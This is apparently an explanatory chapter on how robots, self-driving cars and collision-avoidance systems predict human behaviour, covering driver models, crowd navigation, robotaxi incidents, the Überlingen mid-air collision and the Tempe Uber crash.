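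Decision time matters most in emergencies. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding driver cognition and decision-making behaviors in high-risk scenarios*, put 58 drivers in a simulator. When a car cut in from the side, 54 braked and four steered away. When a car ahead suddenly stopped, nine braked and 49 steered, and 18 crashed. Braking in the second scenario began after an average of 1.42 seconds, during which a car at 80 km/h travels about 32 metres. A forecast that drivers will immediately take the best action would badly overestimate how much room they leave. Bontje and colleagues note that the study's accumulation model captured the steering in the second scenario but not after a cut-in.

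Accumulation models don't always predict better than simpler ones. In a 2025 test on pedestrians by Tian and colleagues, an existing accumulation model matched behaviour in fewer conditions than a choice model based on a perceptual threshold. In a 2018 study of braking by Xue and colleagues, an ordinary statistical regression fitted the data better. Bontje and colleagues add that researchers tested most of the 28 models only on the data they had fitted them to. The field is also small, and 23 of the 28 publications share at least one author with the review.

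### Predictions tested on real roads

Kwon and colleagues, Smith and Zhang, and Swamy and colleagues used questionnaires, games and simulations, and Zgonnikov studied left turns in a driving simulator. Some evidence-accumulation research uses data from real emergencies. In 2016, Markkula and colleagues found that drivers in real rear-end conflicts braked in response to looming, not after a fixed delay, although the researchers didn't fit an accumulation model to the data. In 2021, Svärd and colleagues fitted one to data from real crashes and near-crashes. The model worked better when it gave looming less weight while drivers looked away from the road, instead of ignoring it.

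Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, applied prospect theory to real traffic at a roundabout. They studied 67 pairs of cars, each with one car already on the roundabout and another deciding whether to enter in front of it. The prospect-theory model predicted 95.45% of decisions correctly. A simple rule that the car due to arrive first goes first predicted 81.82% correctly, a difference of at most nine pairs.

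They also trained a neural network, which was right 97% of the time when they divided the recordings into one-second pieces and shuffled them. But pieces from the same encounter could then appear in both the training and the test data. On pairs of cars it hadn't seen before, the network was right only 65% of the time. With so few encounters to learn from, a model with a built-in theory had a large advantage.

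It is less clear that the theory needed to assume biased choice. The fitted value curve was almost a straight line. Under the fitted weights, a 5% chance counted as about 12%, in line with prospect theory and contrary to the poaching experiments. But Sun and colleagues calculated the chance that the car on the roundabout would give way, using a formula based on the two cars' arrival times, rather than measuring it. The weights may therefore be correcting for errors in that formula, not describing an error by the drivers. They didn't test an expected-utility model, which could have helped to settle this.

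In *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic*, Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) tested a richer model developed by Markkula's group. It combines evidence accumulation, imperfect perception and reasoning about what the other driver wants. They compared it with a standard neural network, Trajectron++, and with logistic regression, a simple statistical method. They used three datasets, one from drone footage of real roundabouts and two from driving simulators.

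On the real roundabouts, the cognitive model's predicted paths were off by 1.08 metres on average, compared with 1.43 for Trajectron++ and 1.33 for logistic regression. The comparison favoured the cognitive model in two ways. The researchers limited the other models to similar information, because the cognitive model can handle only two cars and their current positions and speeds. They also used Trajectron++ to turn the cognitive model's forecast of whether and when a car would go into a full path.

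Letting both simulated drivers reason about each other brought little benefit. A simpler version, in which the car with priority kept its speed, did better more often on unusual cases. The researchers chose as unusual the smallest gaps that drivers accepted and the largest they refused. Drivers who accept the smallest gaps are the most likely to surprise a car that has right of way. On measures other than path error, the cognitive model significantly beat logistic regression in six of eight comparisons on these cases. It never significantly beat Trajectron++ and lost to it in two of eight, so its theory of how people decide gave it no clear advantage over the neural network.

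## Robots moving among pedestrians: when to stop trusting the model

Most of the driver models tested at yellow lights and roundabouts did not change, even when they predicted a particular person badly. A robot moving among pedestrians can compare its forecast with a person's steps several times a second, and rely on the model less when the steps stop matching the forecast.

The forecast often starts from where the person is going. Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009), in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, assumed that people walk efficiently towards a destination, with some randomness. Their method learns a penalty for each feature of the surroundings from recordings of people walking. It then applies the noisy-rational formula to whole paths, so paths with lower total penalties are more likely.

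Suppose people in an office can reach the lift by a 10-metre route across open floor or a 9-metre route that squeezes past a desk, and 88% take the longer one. If each metre adds a penalty of 1 unit and the rationality coefficient is 1, the longer route's total penalty must be 2 units lower, so squeezing past the desk adds the same penalty as walking 3 metres. In another office, where going past a desk saves 4 metres, the same penalties predict that 73% of people will squeeze past. Someone who had only a map of where people walked in the first office couldn't make that prediction. Ziebart and colleagues emphasise this advantage, since a robot often works in a building where nobody has recorded any walkers or someone has moved the furniture. *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (2019), a survey of the field, calls their work influential.

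A goal-based forecast goes wrong when the person is heading somewhere the robot doesn't know about, or avoiding something it can't see.

### A drone that checks its own forecasts

The small drone that Fisac and colleagues flew around a walking person uses a simple goal-based forecast. The best step is the one that leads straight to a known destination, and any detour lowers a step's value by the extra distance. The person walks at about 1 metre per second, while the drone flies at no more than a quarter of that speed in any one direction. It can't dodge at the last moment, so it has to plan ahead. It does this in a repeating cycle:

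1. The drone starts with about ten possible rationality coefficients, from low to high, and a probability for each.
2. When the person takes a step, the noisy-rational formula gives the chance of that step under each coefficient. The drone raises the probability of the coefficients that made the step likely and lowers the others, following the rules of probability.
3. It moves all the probabilities slightly back towards equality, so that recent steps count for more than old ones.
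4. It calculates where the person might be at each future moment under each coefficient, and averages the results using the probabilities.
5. It plans a route that avoids any point where the chance of being too close to the person at that moment is above 1%, with a margin for its own flying errors.

To see how quickly this works, suppose that there are only two possible coefficients, 5 and 0.1, and that the drone starts by giving each a probability of 50%. The person can go straight or swerve, and swerving is worth 1 unit less. With a coefficient of 5, the chance of a swerve is 0.7%. With a coefficient of 0.1, it is 47.5%. If the person swerves, the probability of the high coefficient becomes 0.7 / (0.7 + 47.5), or about 1.4%. The table leaves out the third step of the cycle:

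| What the drone has seen | Probability that the coefficient is 5 | Forecast chance that the next step is a swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 24% |
| One swerve | 1.4% | 47% |
| One swerve, then seven straight steps | 55% | 22% |

The drone loses confidence after one surprising step and needs seven ordinary ones to regain it, which is sensible when a collision is worse than a detour. Without the third step of the cycle, which limits how sure the drone can become, a long run of ordinary steps would make it slow to react. After ten ordinary steps in a row, the probability of the high coefficient would be 99.8%, and one swerve would lower it only to 89%.

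Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings, then replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared the updating method with coefficients fixed at 10, which amounts to constant high confidence, and at 0.05, which amounts to almost none.

| Where the person walked | Closest distance to the person | Drone's travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to a known destination | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
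| Around a coffee spill missing from the model | Largest with updating | Shortest with updating |
| To two known destinations, then an unknown one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with updating |

Surprisingly, the drone with constant low confidence came closer to people at the spill than the updating drone did. This is probably because a coefficient near zero treats people as stepping at random. Random steps make little progress, so the model predicts that people will stay near the same spot, but people walking around a spill keep moving forward. A very uncertain forecast can therefore be wrong in a particular direction, and it isn't always safer.

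The updating method can detect that the model is wrong, but not how it is wrong. After the first person avoids the spill, the drone's model still doesn't include the spill, so it will fail to predict the next person's swerve too. Even after a hundred people swerve at the same place, lowering the coefficient can't raise the predicted chance of a swerve above 50%, because a noisy-rational model can't make the action it scores as worse the more likely one.

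The drone can do better if it has a list of possible explanations for a person's behaviour. Fisac and colleagues show how to update the probabilities of several known destinations along with the coefficient, and suggest doing the same for distracted, cautious and aggressive drivers. They also suggest re-estimating the rest of the model when confidence falls. Either way, the drone must first see at least one surprising step. This delay matters little at walking pace, but a waiting car may already be in the junction when an oncoming driver first shows signs of not stopping.

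### The freezing robot

Fisac and colleagues tested one walker at a time and left crowds for later work. With many people, a method that becomes more cautious whenever it is unsure can bring the robot to a standstill. If each of 20 people independently has a 5% chance of getting in the robot's way on a certain path, the chance that at least one of them does is 64%. Keeping that total below 1% would require a chance of about 0.05% per person, and in a busy room no path is likely to meet that standard.

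Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause analysed this failure in 2010 and called it the freezing robot problem. Other researchers had tried to solve it by forecasting each person's movement more precisely. Trautman argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013) that precision isn't enough. If several people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, it may predict each person's path exactly and still find no gap, so it makes a long detour around the group. More generally, if the robot treats everyone's path as fixed, each additional person reduces the space it can move through, until a dense enough crowd leaves it no route.

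People get through dense crowds because they make room for each other. In one recording that Trautman uses, a group walking side by side moves apart when someone comes the other way. A forecast that treats the group's path as fixed is therefore accurate only if the group ignores the robot.

Trautman's remedy is to forecast everyone's movements together, with the robot as one of the walkers. The method starts with a separate forecast for each of them, then multiplies the probability of every combination of paths by a factor that is small if two walkers come close:

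factor = 1 − α × exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between two walkers at a given moment, h sets how much room they keep, and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when the walkers are in the same place, 0.40 when they are h apart, and 0.99 when they are 3h apart.

Suppose a robot and a person meet head-on in a corridor. Taken separately, each has a 70% chance of going straight and a 30% chance of stepping aside. If both go straight, they collide, so this combination gets a factor of 0.01 and the other three each get a factor of 1.

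| Robot | Person | Separate forecasts | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Straight | 49% | 1% |
| Straight | Steps aside | 21% | 41% |
| Steps aside | Straight | 21% | 41% |
| Steps aside | Steps aside | 9% | 17% |

The joint forecast raises the chance that the person steps aside from 30% to 58%. The robot carries out its part of the most likely combination of movements. Two combinations are tied for most likely, so the person's next movement determines which one the robot follows. If the person keeps coming, the forecast shifts and the robot steps aside.

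Trautman considered and rejected a bolder approach, in which the robot fixes its own path first and then predicts how people will respond. In the corridor, if the robot is certain to go straight, the joint forecast gives a 98% chance that the person will step aside. A robot using this method would go straight every time, even when the person was looking at a phone. Trautman writes that the approach would be obnoxious and potentially dangerous, because it assumes that the robot can control the crowd.

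### Lunchtime in the cafeteria

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested these ideas in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. A wheeled robot had to travel 6 metres through the lunchtime crowd, between the buffet, the pizza counter and the drinks machine. At first, people in the busier crowds hardly noticed it, so the researchers built it up to roughly the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat and a tablet for a face. They completed 488 runs over about three months.

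An operator walked nearby and stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither the robot nor the person was doing anything to avoid a collision. The researchers counted these runs as unsafe, so the figures below measure emergency stops, not collisions. The last column is a rough estimate of the results if all three planners had faced the same mix of sparse and dense crowds.

| How the planner forecast people's movements | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs, same mix of crowds |
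|---|---|---|---|
| Each person separately | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Jointly, with one destination per person | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Jointly, with several possible destinations | 108 | 19% | 32% |

Trautman and colleagues conclude from the overall rates that the planner with separate forecasts was unsafe more than three times as often as the best joint planner. But it also faced denser crowds, with about 46% of its runs in the four densest bands, compared with 19% for the best joint planner. The last column adjusts for this by applying each joint planner's unsafe rate in each band to the mix of crowds that the planner with separate forecasts faced. The adjustment reduces the best joint planner's advantage to a factor of about two. This estimate is uncertain because the best joint planner made only five runs in the two densest bands, all of them unsafe. The operator's presence may also have affected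 how people behaved.

When the planner with separate forecasts found no safe way through the crowd, it usually tried to creep along the walls rather than freezing in the middle of the room. It couldn't steer precisely enough there, so the overcautious forecast made the robot less safe. A fourth planner drove straight towards the destination and slowed down or stopped when necessary. It was safe by design, but it couldn't get through crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre. At most densities, the best joint planner took about as long as people steering the robot by remote control. No planner worked well above 0.8 people per square metre, when the crowd was almost shoulder to shoulder.

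Adding several possible destinations made the joint planner safer but no faster, and Trautman and colleagues concluded that modelling how people make room matters more than modelling where each of them is going. Later work combines the two. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (2024) uses a method similar to Ziebart and colleagues' to learn what a group of walkers values from their recorded paths. At a busy campus intersection, this method predicted paths more accurately than a version that treats each person separately, and more accurately than methods that simply imitate walkers.

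When someone blocked the robot's path in the cafeteria, the best joint planner stopped the robot and turned it on the spot to look for a way out. One visitor realised this and delayed the robot by repeatedly moving round to stay in front of it. Trautman and colleagues called this the "robot dance" and found it funny, but the same trick would be a more serious problem for a passenger in a driverless car.

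### Cars that move to make others yield

Other researchers adopted something close to the approach Trautman rejected. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) argue in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* that a car which only predicts other drivers and stays out of their way will be defensive and hard for others to understand. Their car instead predicts how a driver would respond to each move the car could make, then picks the move with the best result for itself. Sadigh explains in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* that this makes the car the leader in a game and the human driver the follower.

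The researchers predicted the driver's response by assuming that the driver would choose the best action for a set of goals, such as avoiding collisions and keeping away from the edge of the road. They used people's driving in a simulator to learn how much each goal mattered. The car's planning produced behaviour that looks like signalling, although nobody had programmed it to signal. The car merged in front of a person to make them slow down, blocked two lanes to make them move to a third, and reversed slightly at a junction to let them go first. The researchers report that tests with people support the approach, and Sadigh describes the resulting driving as more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer.

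Under the rational model, a driver who sees the autonomous car always brakes to avoid a crash, so merging in front is safe. Merging is dangerous if the driver doesn't see the car or doesn't care. A wrong prediction is also more harmful than it would be for a car that keeps out of the way, because after the merge only the other driver can prevent a crash.

Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, reduce this risk by allowing for noisy choices and having the car test the other driver first, for example by inching forward at a junction. In the earlier left-turn example, going was worthwhile only if the chance that the oncoming driver failed to stop was below 0.5%. Suppose 2% of drivers aren't paying attention and won't stop. When the car inches forward, 90% of attentive drivers slow down at once, while only 5% of inattentive ones happen to slow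 down. If the driver slows, the chance that they are inattentive falls to 0.1%, so the car can go. If not, the chance rises to 16%, and the car should wait. The researchers found that testing drivers this way revealed their driving style or attention significantly better than simply watching them.

This gives the car information the drone didn't have, because the drone only watched what people did anyway. But it works only while drivers respond honestly. A driver who knows the car is just testing may refuse to slow down, and the car will wait.

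Drivers may also resent a car that pushes in. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) points out that people aren't perfectly rational and that an aggressive car will affect how they behave. It adds to the car's goals a penalty for inconveniencing other drivers. The same penalty helped explain how people drove in recordings of real traffic, which suggests that human drivers give up some advantage to avoid inconveniencing others. A model in which they care only about their own progress and safety would leave this out.

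### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

A pedestrian can take advantage of a car that is sure to brake, just as a car can take advantage of a driver who is sure to brake. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) analyses this as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. He observes that pedestrians today usually give way to cars even when they have right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver may be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car is never drunk or distracted and it follows the law, so pedestrians can cross "with impunity" if it has room to brake.

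The argument depends on how the pedestrian values the risk. Suppose crossing immediately saves 1 unit of time and being hit is as bad as losing 10,000 units. Crossing is then worthwhile if the chance of being hit is below 1 in 10,000. If 1 in 1,000 human drivers would fail to stop, the expected loss from stepping out is 10 units, so the pedestrian waits. If 1 in 100,000 self-driving cars would fail to stop, the expected loss is only 0.1 units, so the pedestrian crosses.

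Millard-Ball expects self-driving cars to be slow in busy city centres. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, he compares riding in one to driving through a crowd of five-year-olds with no adults in charge. Cyclists could ride in the middle of the lane, and self-driving cars could cut in front of each other. Cities could respond by fencing off the pavement, removing crossings and fining people who cross elsewhere, or they could give the streets to pedestrians and have cars drop people off at the edge of the centre.

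In rock-paper-scissors, a player can avoid being exploited by choosing moves at random, but a car can't randomize whether it stops for pedestrians, because it would sometimes hit one. It can only slow down earlier, or rely on the law and street design to keep people off the road.

Millard-Ball's forecast is itself a rational-choice model, since it assumes that pedestrians know roughly how reliable the cars are and act on that knowledge. Known biases could make pedestrians step out more or less often than he predicts. Under prospect theory's usual weights, people exaggerate tiny risks, so they would step out less often. But participants in the poaching game treated a small chance of meeting a ranger as close to zero, and pedestrians like them would step out more often.

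Pedestrians might also overestimate what a car can do. Even if a car travelling at 48 km/h reacts instantly and brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 13 metres to stop. It will hit someone who steps out 10 metres ahead, whatever its software does. Automated cars don't always react in time either, as the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, showed in 2018. As long as most cars still have human drivers, pedestrians also have to recognise which ones are safe to step in front of.

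### What robotaxis have shown so far

Millard-Ball hadn't tried it himself. He said in UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* that he would like to, but he never noticed a self-driving car in time. People in many cities now have the chance. By August 2026, Waymo was putting its driverless cars into 15 American cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), and the cars kept encountering situations they weren't prepared to handle.

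Reported incidents are relevant to the argument but don't settle it. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. A close call could mean that a pedestrian relied on the car to stop, as Millard-Ball predicts, or that the car was slow to react to someone who was being careful. According to Waymo's own data, its cars are much less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. This is also consistent with Millard-Ball's prediction, since a car that always gave way to people stepping out would have few crashes and many delays.

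In August 2026, a two-year-old fell while crossing a street in San Francisco with her father, and a Waymo car stopped within 13 feet (4 metres) of her. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the father thought the car had nearly run her over, while Waymo said it wouldn't have hit her. The girl didn't choose to fall, so no model of her goals would have predicted it, whether it assumed she was rational or biased. A car can prepare for such a fall only by leaving enough room for a person to do something unexpected.

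Sudden stops can also hurt the people inside the car. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) reports that hard braking had injured test drivers at both companies. If pedestrians did start stepping out more often, passengers could be injured as well as delayed.

A direct test of Millard-Ball's argument would compare how often people step out in front of robotaxis and human-driven cars at the same crossings, when the cars are equally far away and moving at the same speed. Researchers would need to repeat the count as residents got used to robotaxis. If he is right, people should step out in front of robotaxis more often, and the difference should grow as they learn that robotaxis stop.

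## Pilots and collision warnings: planning for people who may not comply

A robotaxi that detects a likely collision can brake by itself. The collision-avoidance system in an airliner can only advise the pilots, so its designers have to predict how quickly and accurately pilots will follow the advice.

All large transport aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It works independently of air traffic control, as a last resort when controllers fail to keep two aircraft apart. A booklet from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, describes the main version, TCAS II. TCAS II queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio, works out each one's distance and height, and estimates the time until it comes closest. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, it announces "traffic, traffic" when an aircraft at a similar height is 48 seconds away, so that the pilots can look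 for it. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb or descend.

If both aircraft have TCAS II, the first computer to choose a direction sends a message that restricts the other to the opposite direction. One crew hears "climb, climb" and the other hears "descend, descend".

To choose a direction, TCAS II projects where each manoeuvre would take the aircraft, which requires a forecast of the pilot. These are its standard assumptions, where g is the acceleration due to gravity:

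| | First advisory | Later, stronger advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot begins to respond within | 5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Acceleration | 0.25 g | 0.35 g |
| Vertical speed reached | 1,500 feet per minute | 2,500 feet per minute |

If the pilot of a level aircraft does exactly this, the aircraft moves about 710 feet up or down in 35 seconds. The TCAS II target at this height is 600 feet of separation, so only one crew needs to comply. Each further second of delay reduces the movement by 25 feet, and a pilot who takes ten seconds to respond falls just short of 600 feet.

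### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen, on Lake Constance, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders, radio recordings and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer (*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004). Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet, on paths crossing at right angles. The only controller on duty in the Zurich control room was also guiding a third aircraft from another workstation, and he noticed the danger late.

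| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller orders a quick descent | |
| 36 | Crew begins to descend; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend"; pilot obeys within about two seconds |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent"; pilot obeys |
| 13 | | Crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
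| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb"; crew keeps descending | |

In the Tupolev's cockpit, a copilot who had no duties on this flight pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The captain answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The copilot mentioned the instruction again just before the collision, but nobody responded.

The captain had good reasons to trust the controller, who could see both aircraft on radar, sounded urgent and gave the same order twice. The Tupolev's manual described keeping a lookout and obeying controllers as the most important ways to avoid collisions, and TCAS as an additional aid. Another passage prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory, but neither the manual nor the international rules clearly covered a conflict between TCAS and a controller. The crew had learned about TCAS in a classroom and a parked aircraft, without simulator practice. The captain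 may not have known that TCAS would normally send the other aircraft the opposite way. The BFU couldn't determine which of these reasons mattered most, but found it understandable that he thought his decision was correct. It still listed the descent against the advisory as an immediate cause of the accident.

If the Tupolev's captain believed that the Boeing would stay at 36,000 feet, a rational-choice model would predict that he would descend, as the controller had ordered. The TCAS instructions were based on the assumption that he would follow them instead. The Boeing's pilot did follow his, which put his aircraft in the Tupolev's path. The collision happened at 34,890 feet, so if the Boeing's pilot had also ignored TCAS and stayed at 36,000 feet, the aircraft would have passed about 1,100 feet apart.

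Three months later, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever a controller says, unless doing so is too dangerous. *Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM*, guidance from the airlines' association IATA and Europe's air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, now contains the same instruction for crews. The FAA also urges airlines to make simulator practice standard and to include a variety of encounters.

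Engineers also changed the logic of TCAS II. Version 7.1, whose standard appeared in 2008, can detect when two aircraft are both climbing or both descending because one crew isn't following its advisory, and reverse the advice. Over Überlingen, a reversal would have told the Boeing's crew to climb and the Tupolev's crew to keep descending. The new version also replaced "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". The old wording always meant to climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots had done the opposite.

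### Choosing when to warn

In 2009, American regulators began formal research on a successor, ACAS X. Its designers give a computer a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave and a penalty for each bad outcome, rather than writing rules for each situation by hand. The computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty.

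Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer (2011), in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, tested an early form of this method. They assigned a penalty of 1 to a near-collision, in which aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The penalty was 0.01 for an initial alert or for reversing the advice, and 0.009 for strengthening it. At one point in a simulated encounter, the expected penalty was 0.044 for telling the pilot to descend, 0.046 for staying silent and 0.055 for telling the pilot to climb. The program therefore told the pilot to descend, and the aircraft passed 441 feet apart vertically. TCAS gave the same advice six seconds later, which resulted in a near-collision.

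A simpler case shows why the best time to warn depends on how the pilot is expected to respond. Suppose another aircraft is 40 seconds away and has a 5% chance of being on a collision course. In 20 seconds the system will be able to tell for certain whether it is. The pilot needs 15 seconds of climbing to get clear, so a warning now leaves 25 seconds to react, and a warning in 20 seconds leaves five. A collision counts as a loss of 1,000 units and an alarm as a loss of 10. As with the car waiting to turn left, the choice is between a small certain loss and a small chance of a very large one.

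| How pilots respond | Expected cost of warning now | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Always after exactly 5 seconds | 10.0 | 0.5 |
| With a one-in-six chance each second | 10.4 | 17.2 |
| Half never respond, the rest as in the row above | 35.2 | 33.9 |
| Never | 60.0 | 50.5 |

The pilots in the first two rows take five seconds on average, but waiting is the right decision only for those in the first row. In the second row, the delay exceeds five seconds about a third of the time, so waiting often leaves too little time to climb. A designer who knew only the average delay would wait in both cases.

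If a pilot never responds, an early warning adds an alarm without making anyone safer. Waiting is better than warning early if more than about 42% of pilots ignore the system and the rest respond irregularly. Expecting pilots to ignore warnings is therefore a reason to warn less often, even though expecting them to respond slowly is a reason to warn earlier.

### What it costs to expect irregular pilots

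Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer used the one-in-six chance in two models of irregular pilots. When the advice changes, the pilot in both models has a one-in-four chance of following the new advice at once. Otherwise, the pilot in the first model stops following any advice, while the pilot in the second may keep following the old advice for a while. Collision-warning logic designed for the second kind of pilot reverses its advice in more situations, to give the pilot time to change direction.

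The researchers also designed one version for pilots who respond predictably. They then tested all three versions and TCAS in half a million simulated encounters based on a model of real air traffic. The table shows near-collisions per 100,000 encounters with each kind of pilot, and how often each system gave an alert.

| System | Predictable pilots | Pilots who may stop following advice | Pilots who may follow old advice | Encounters with an alert |
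|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned for predictable pilots | 5.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 11.5% |
| Planned for pilots who may stop following advice | 5.9 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 12.9% |
| Planned for pilots who may follow old advice | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 13.0% |
| TCAS | 11.3 | 26.9 | 20.6 | 47.5% |

The version planned for predictable pilots has more than twice as many near-collisions when pilots may stop following advice. Planning for pilots who may stop halves that risk and barely affects safety if pilots turn out to be predictable. Even a somewhat wrong model of irregular pilots works well, since each of the two versions planned for irregular pilots does nearly as well with the other kind.

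Planning for pilots who may stop following advice prevents about seven near-collisions per 100,000 encounters but adds about 1,400 alerts, or 200 for each near-collision prevented. Nearly all the extra alerts are therefore needless, and if pilots are predictable, they prevent nothing. The paper gives each alert a weight of 0.01, so that 100 alerts count as much as one near-collision. With that weight, the two versions score about the same, with the version for predictable pilots slightly ahead. The researchers chose the weight rather than measuring it, and whether the added safety is worth having depends on how much harm a needless alarm really does.

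All three versions gave far fewer alerts and had fewer near-collisions than TCAS. But the simulations left out realistic sensor errors, and the other aircraft never had a collision-avoidance system. The simulations therefore don't show how well the method would handle two crews with conflicting instructions, as happened over Überlingen.

The program also tracks whether the pilot is responding. Each second, it compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the speed expected if the pilot were following the advice, and updates its probabilities, much as Fisac and colleagues' drone did with a walking person. It can change the advice if the pilot doesn't seem to be following it. However, *Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors* (2010) raised the concern that logic optimised for an inaccurate model could fail in real encounters.

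### How pilots respond in practice

Real pilots follow advisories less reliably than any of these models assumed. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace to check how pilots flew after an advisory. Their industry article summarising the results, *What's Going On Up There?*, covers nine million flight hours and reports that pilots followed only 38% of advisories and ignored or did the opposite of 58%. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the air traffic controllers' federation, IFATCA, puts opposite manoeuvres alone at 34%.

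Much of the problem was delay. The first check came eight seconds after the advisory. By 12 seconds compliance had improved markedly, although pilots were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly. In Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer's models of irregular pilots, about 60% would have reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds and about 80% after 12. According to FlightGlobal, actual compliance with instructions to climb or descend never exceeded 30%, even when the advisory lasted longer.

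Pilots report higher compliance than the radar study found. EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed* surveyed 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, who said they had not followed 15% of advisories and had done the opposite in 6%. Some of the difference probably comes from pilots who believed they had complied but responded too slowly or too gently for the radar study to count it as compliance.

The most common reason pilots gave for not following an advisory, in 45% of cases, was that they could see the other aircraft. Not complying can then be sensible, because the pilot has information that the system lacks, and American guidance allows it if the crew is sure of keeping a safe distance. But pilots can also look at the wrong aircraft, and the BFU points out that at night and at high altitude it is almost impossible to judge another aircraft's height by eye.

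Compliance also depends on the situation. The FAA notes that pilots ignored most advisories to reverse a climb or descent, and that many of the remaining failures to respond happen on approaches to parallel runways, where aircraft fly close together on purpose. Londner and Moss warn in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* that models that ignore these differences and give every pilot the same chance of responding can underestimate the risk of collision.

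### Earlier warnings or fewer alarms

Earlier warnings help protect pilots who react slowly, but they also flag more aircraft that would have passed safely. The FAA and the airlines rejected collision-avoidance systems from the 1960s and 1970s partly because the systems would have produced so many needless alarms near busy airports that crews would have stopped trusting them.

TCAS II gives pilots less warning at low altitude. Between 1,000 and 2,350 feet above the ground, it issues its instruction to climb or descend when the other aircraft is 15 seconds away. In that time, a level aircraft can climb or descend about 210 feet if its pilot responds as expected, but only about 86 feet if the pilot takes ten seconds to respond. If the two aircraft were on course to meet at the same height and the other crew did nothing, the ten-second delay would lead to a near-collision.

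Needless alarms could also make the forecast of poor compliance come true. If designers expect pilots to respond slowly and set warnings to sound earlier, pilots will get more false alarms and may ignore more of them, which would reduce compliance further. It is unclear how much of the low compliance in Europe has this cause, because the radar study didn't examine pilots' reasons, according to the summary in *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*.

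Some needless alarms can be prevented without delaying warnings. Many occur when an aircraft climbs or descends quickly towards its assigned height while another is flying just above or below. TCAS can't account for the pilot's intention to level off, so the FAA advises pilots who know of nearby traffic to slow their climb or descent for the last 1,000 feet. Airbus offers one function that reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace and another that uses the autopilot to help the crew follow them. An autopilot that flies the manoeuvre can respond promptly every time, which makes a later warning safer. This would not have settled the disagreement in the Tupolev's cockpit, since a captain who trusted the controller more than TCAS could still have switched the autopilot off.

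## The Tempe crash and later robotaxi recalls: predictions that people would follow the rules

An airliner's collision-avoidance system gives advice that the pilots carry out, but in the self-driving cars Uber was testing in 2018, the software drove and a human operator was supposed to take over in an emergency. On the evening of 18 March, one of these cars, a modified Volvo SUV, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, 380 feet from the nearest pedestrian crossing.

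The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents in the United States. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline based on the car's own data. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. From then on, the software repeatedly changed its classification of her:

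| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
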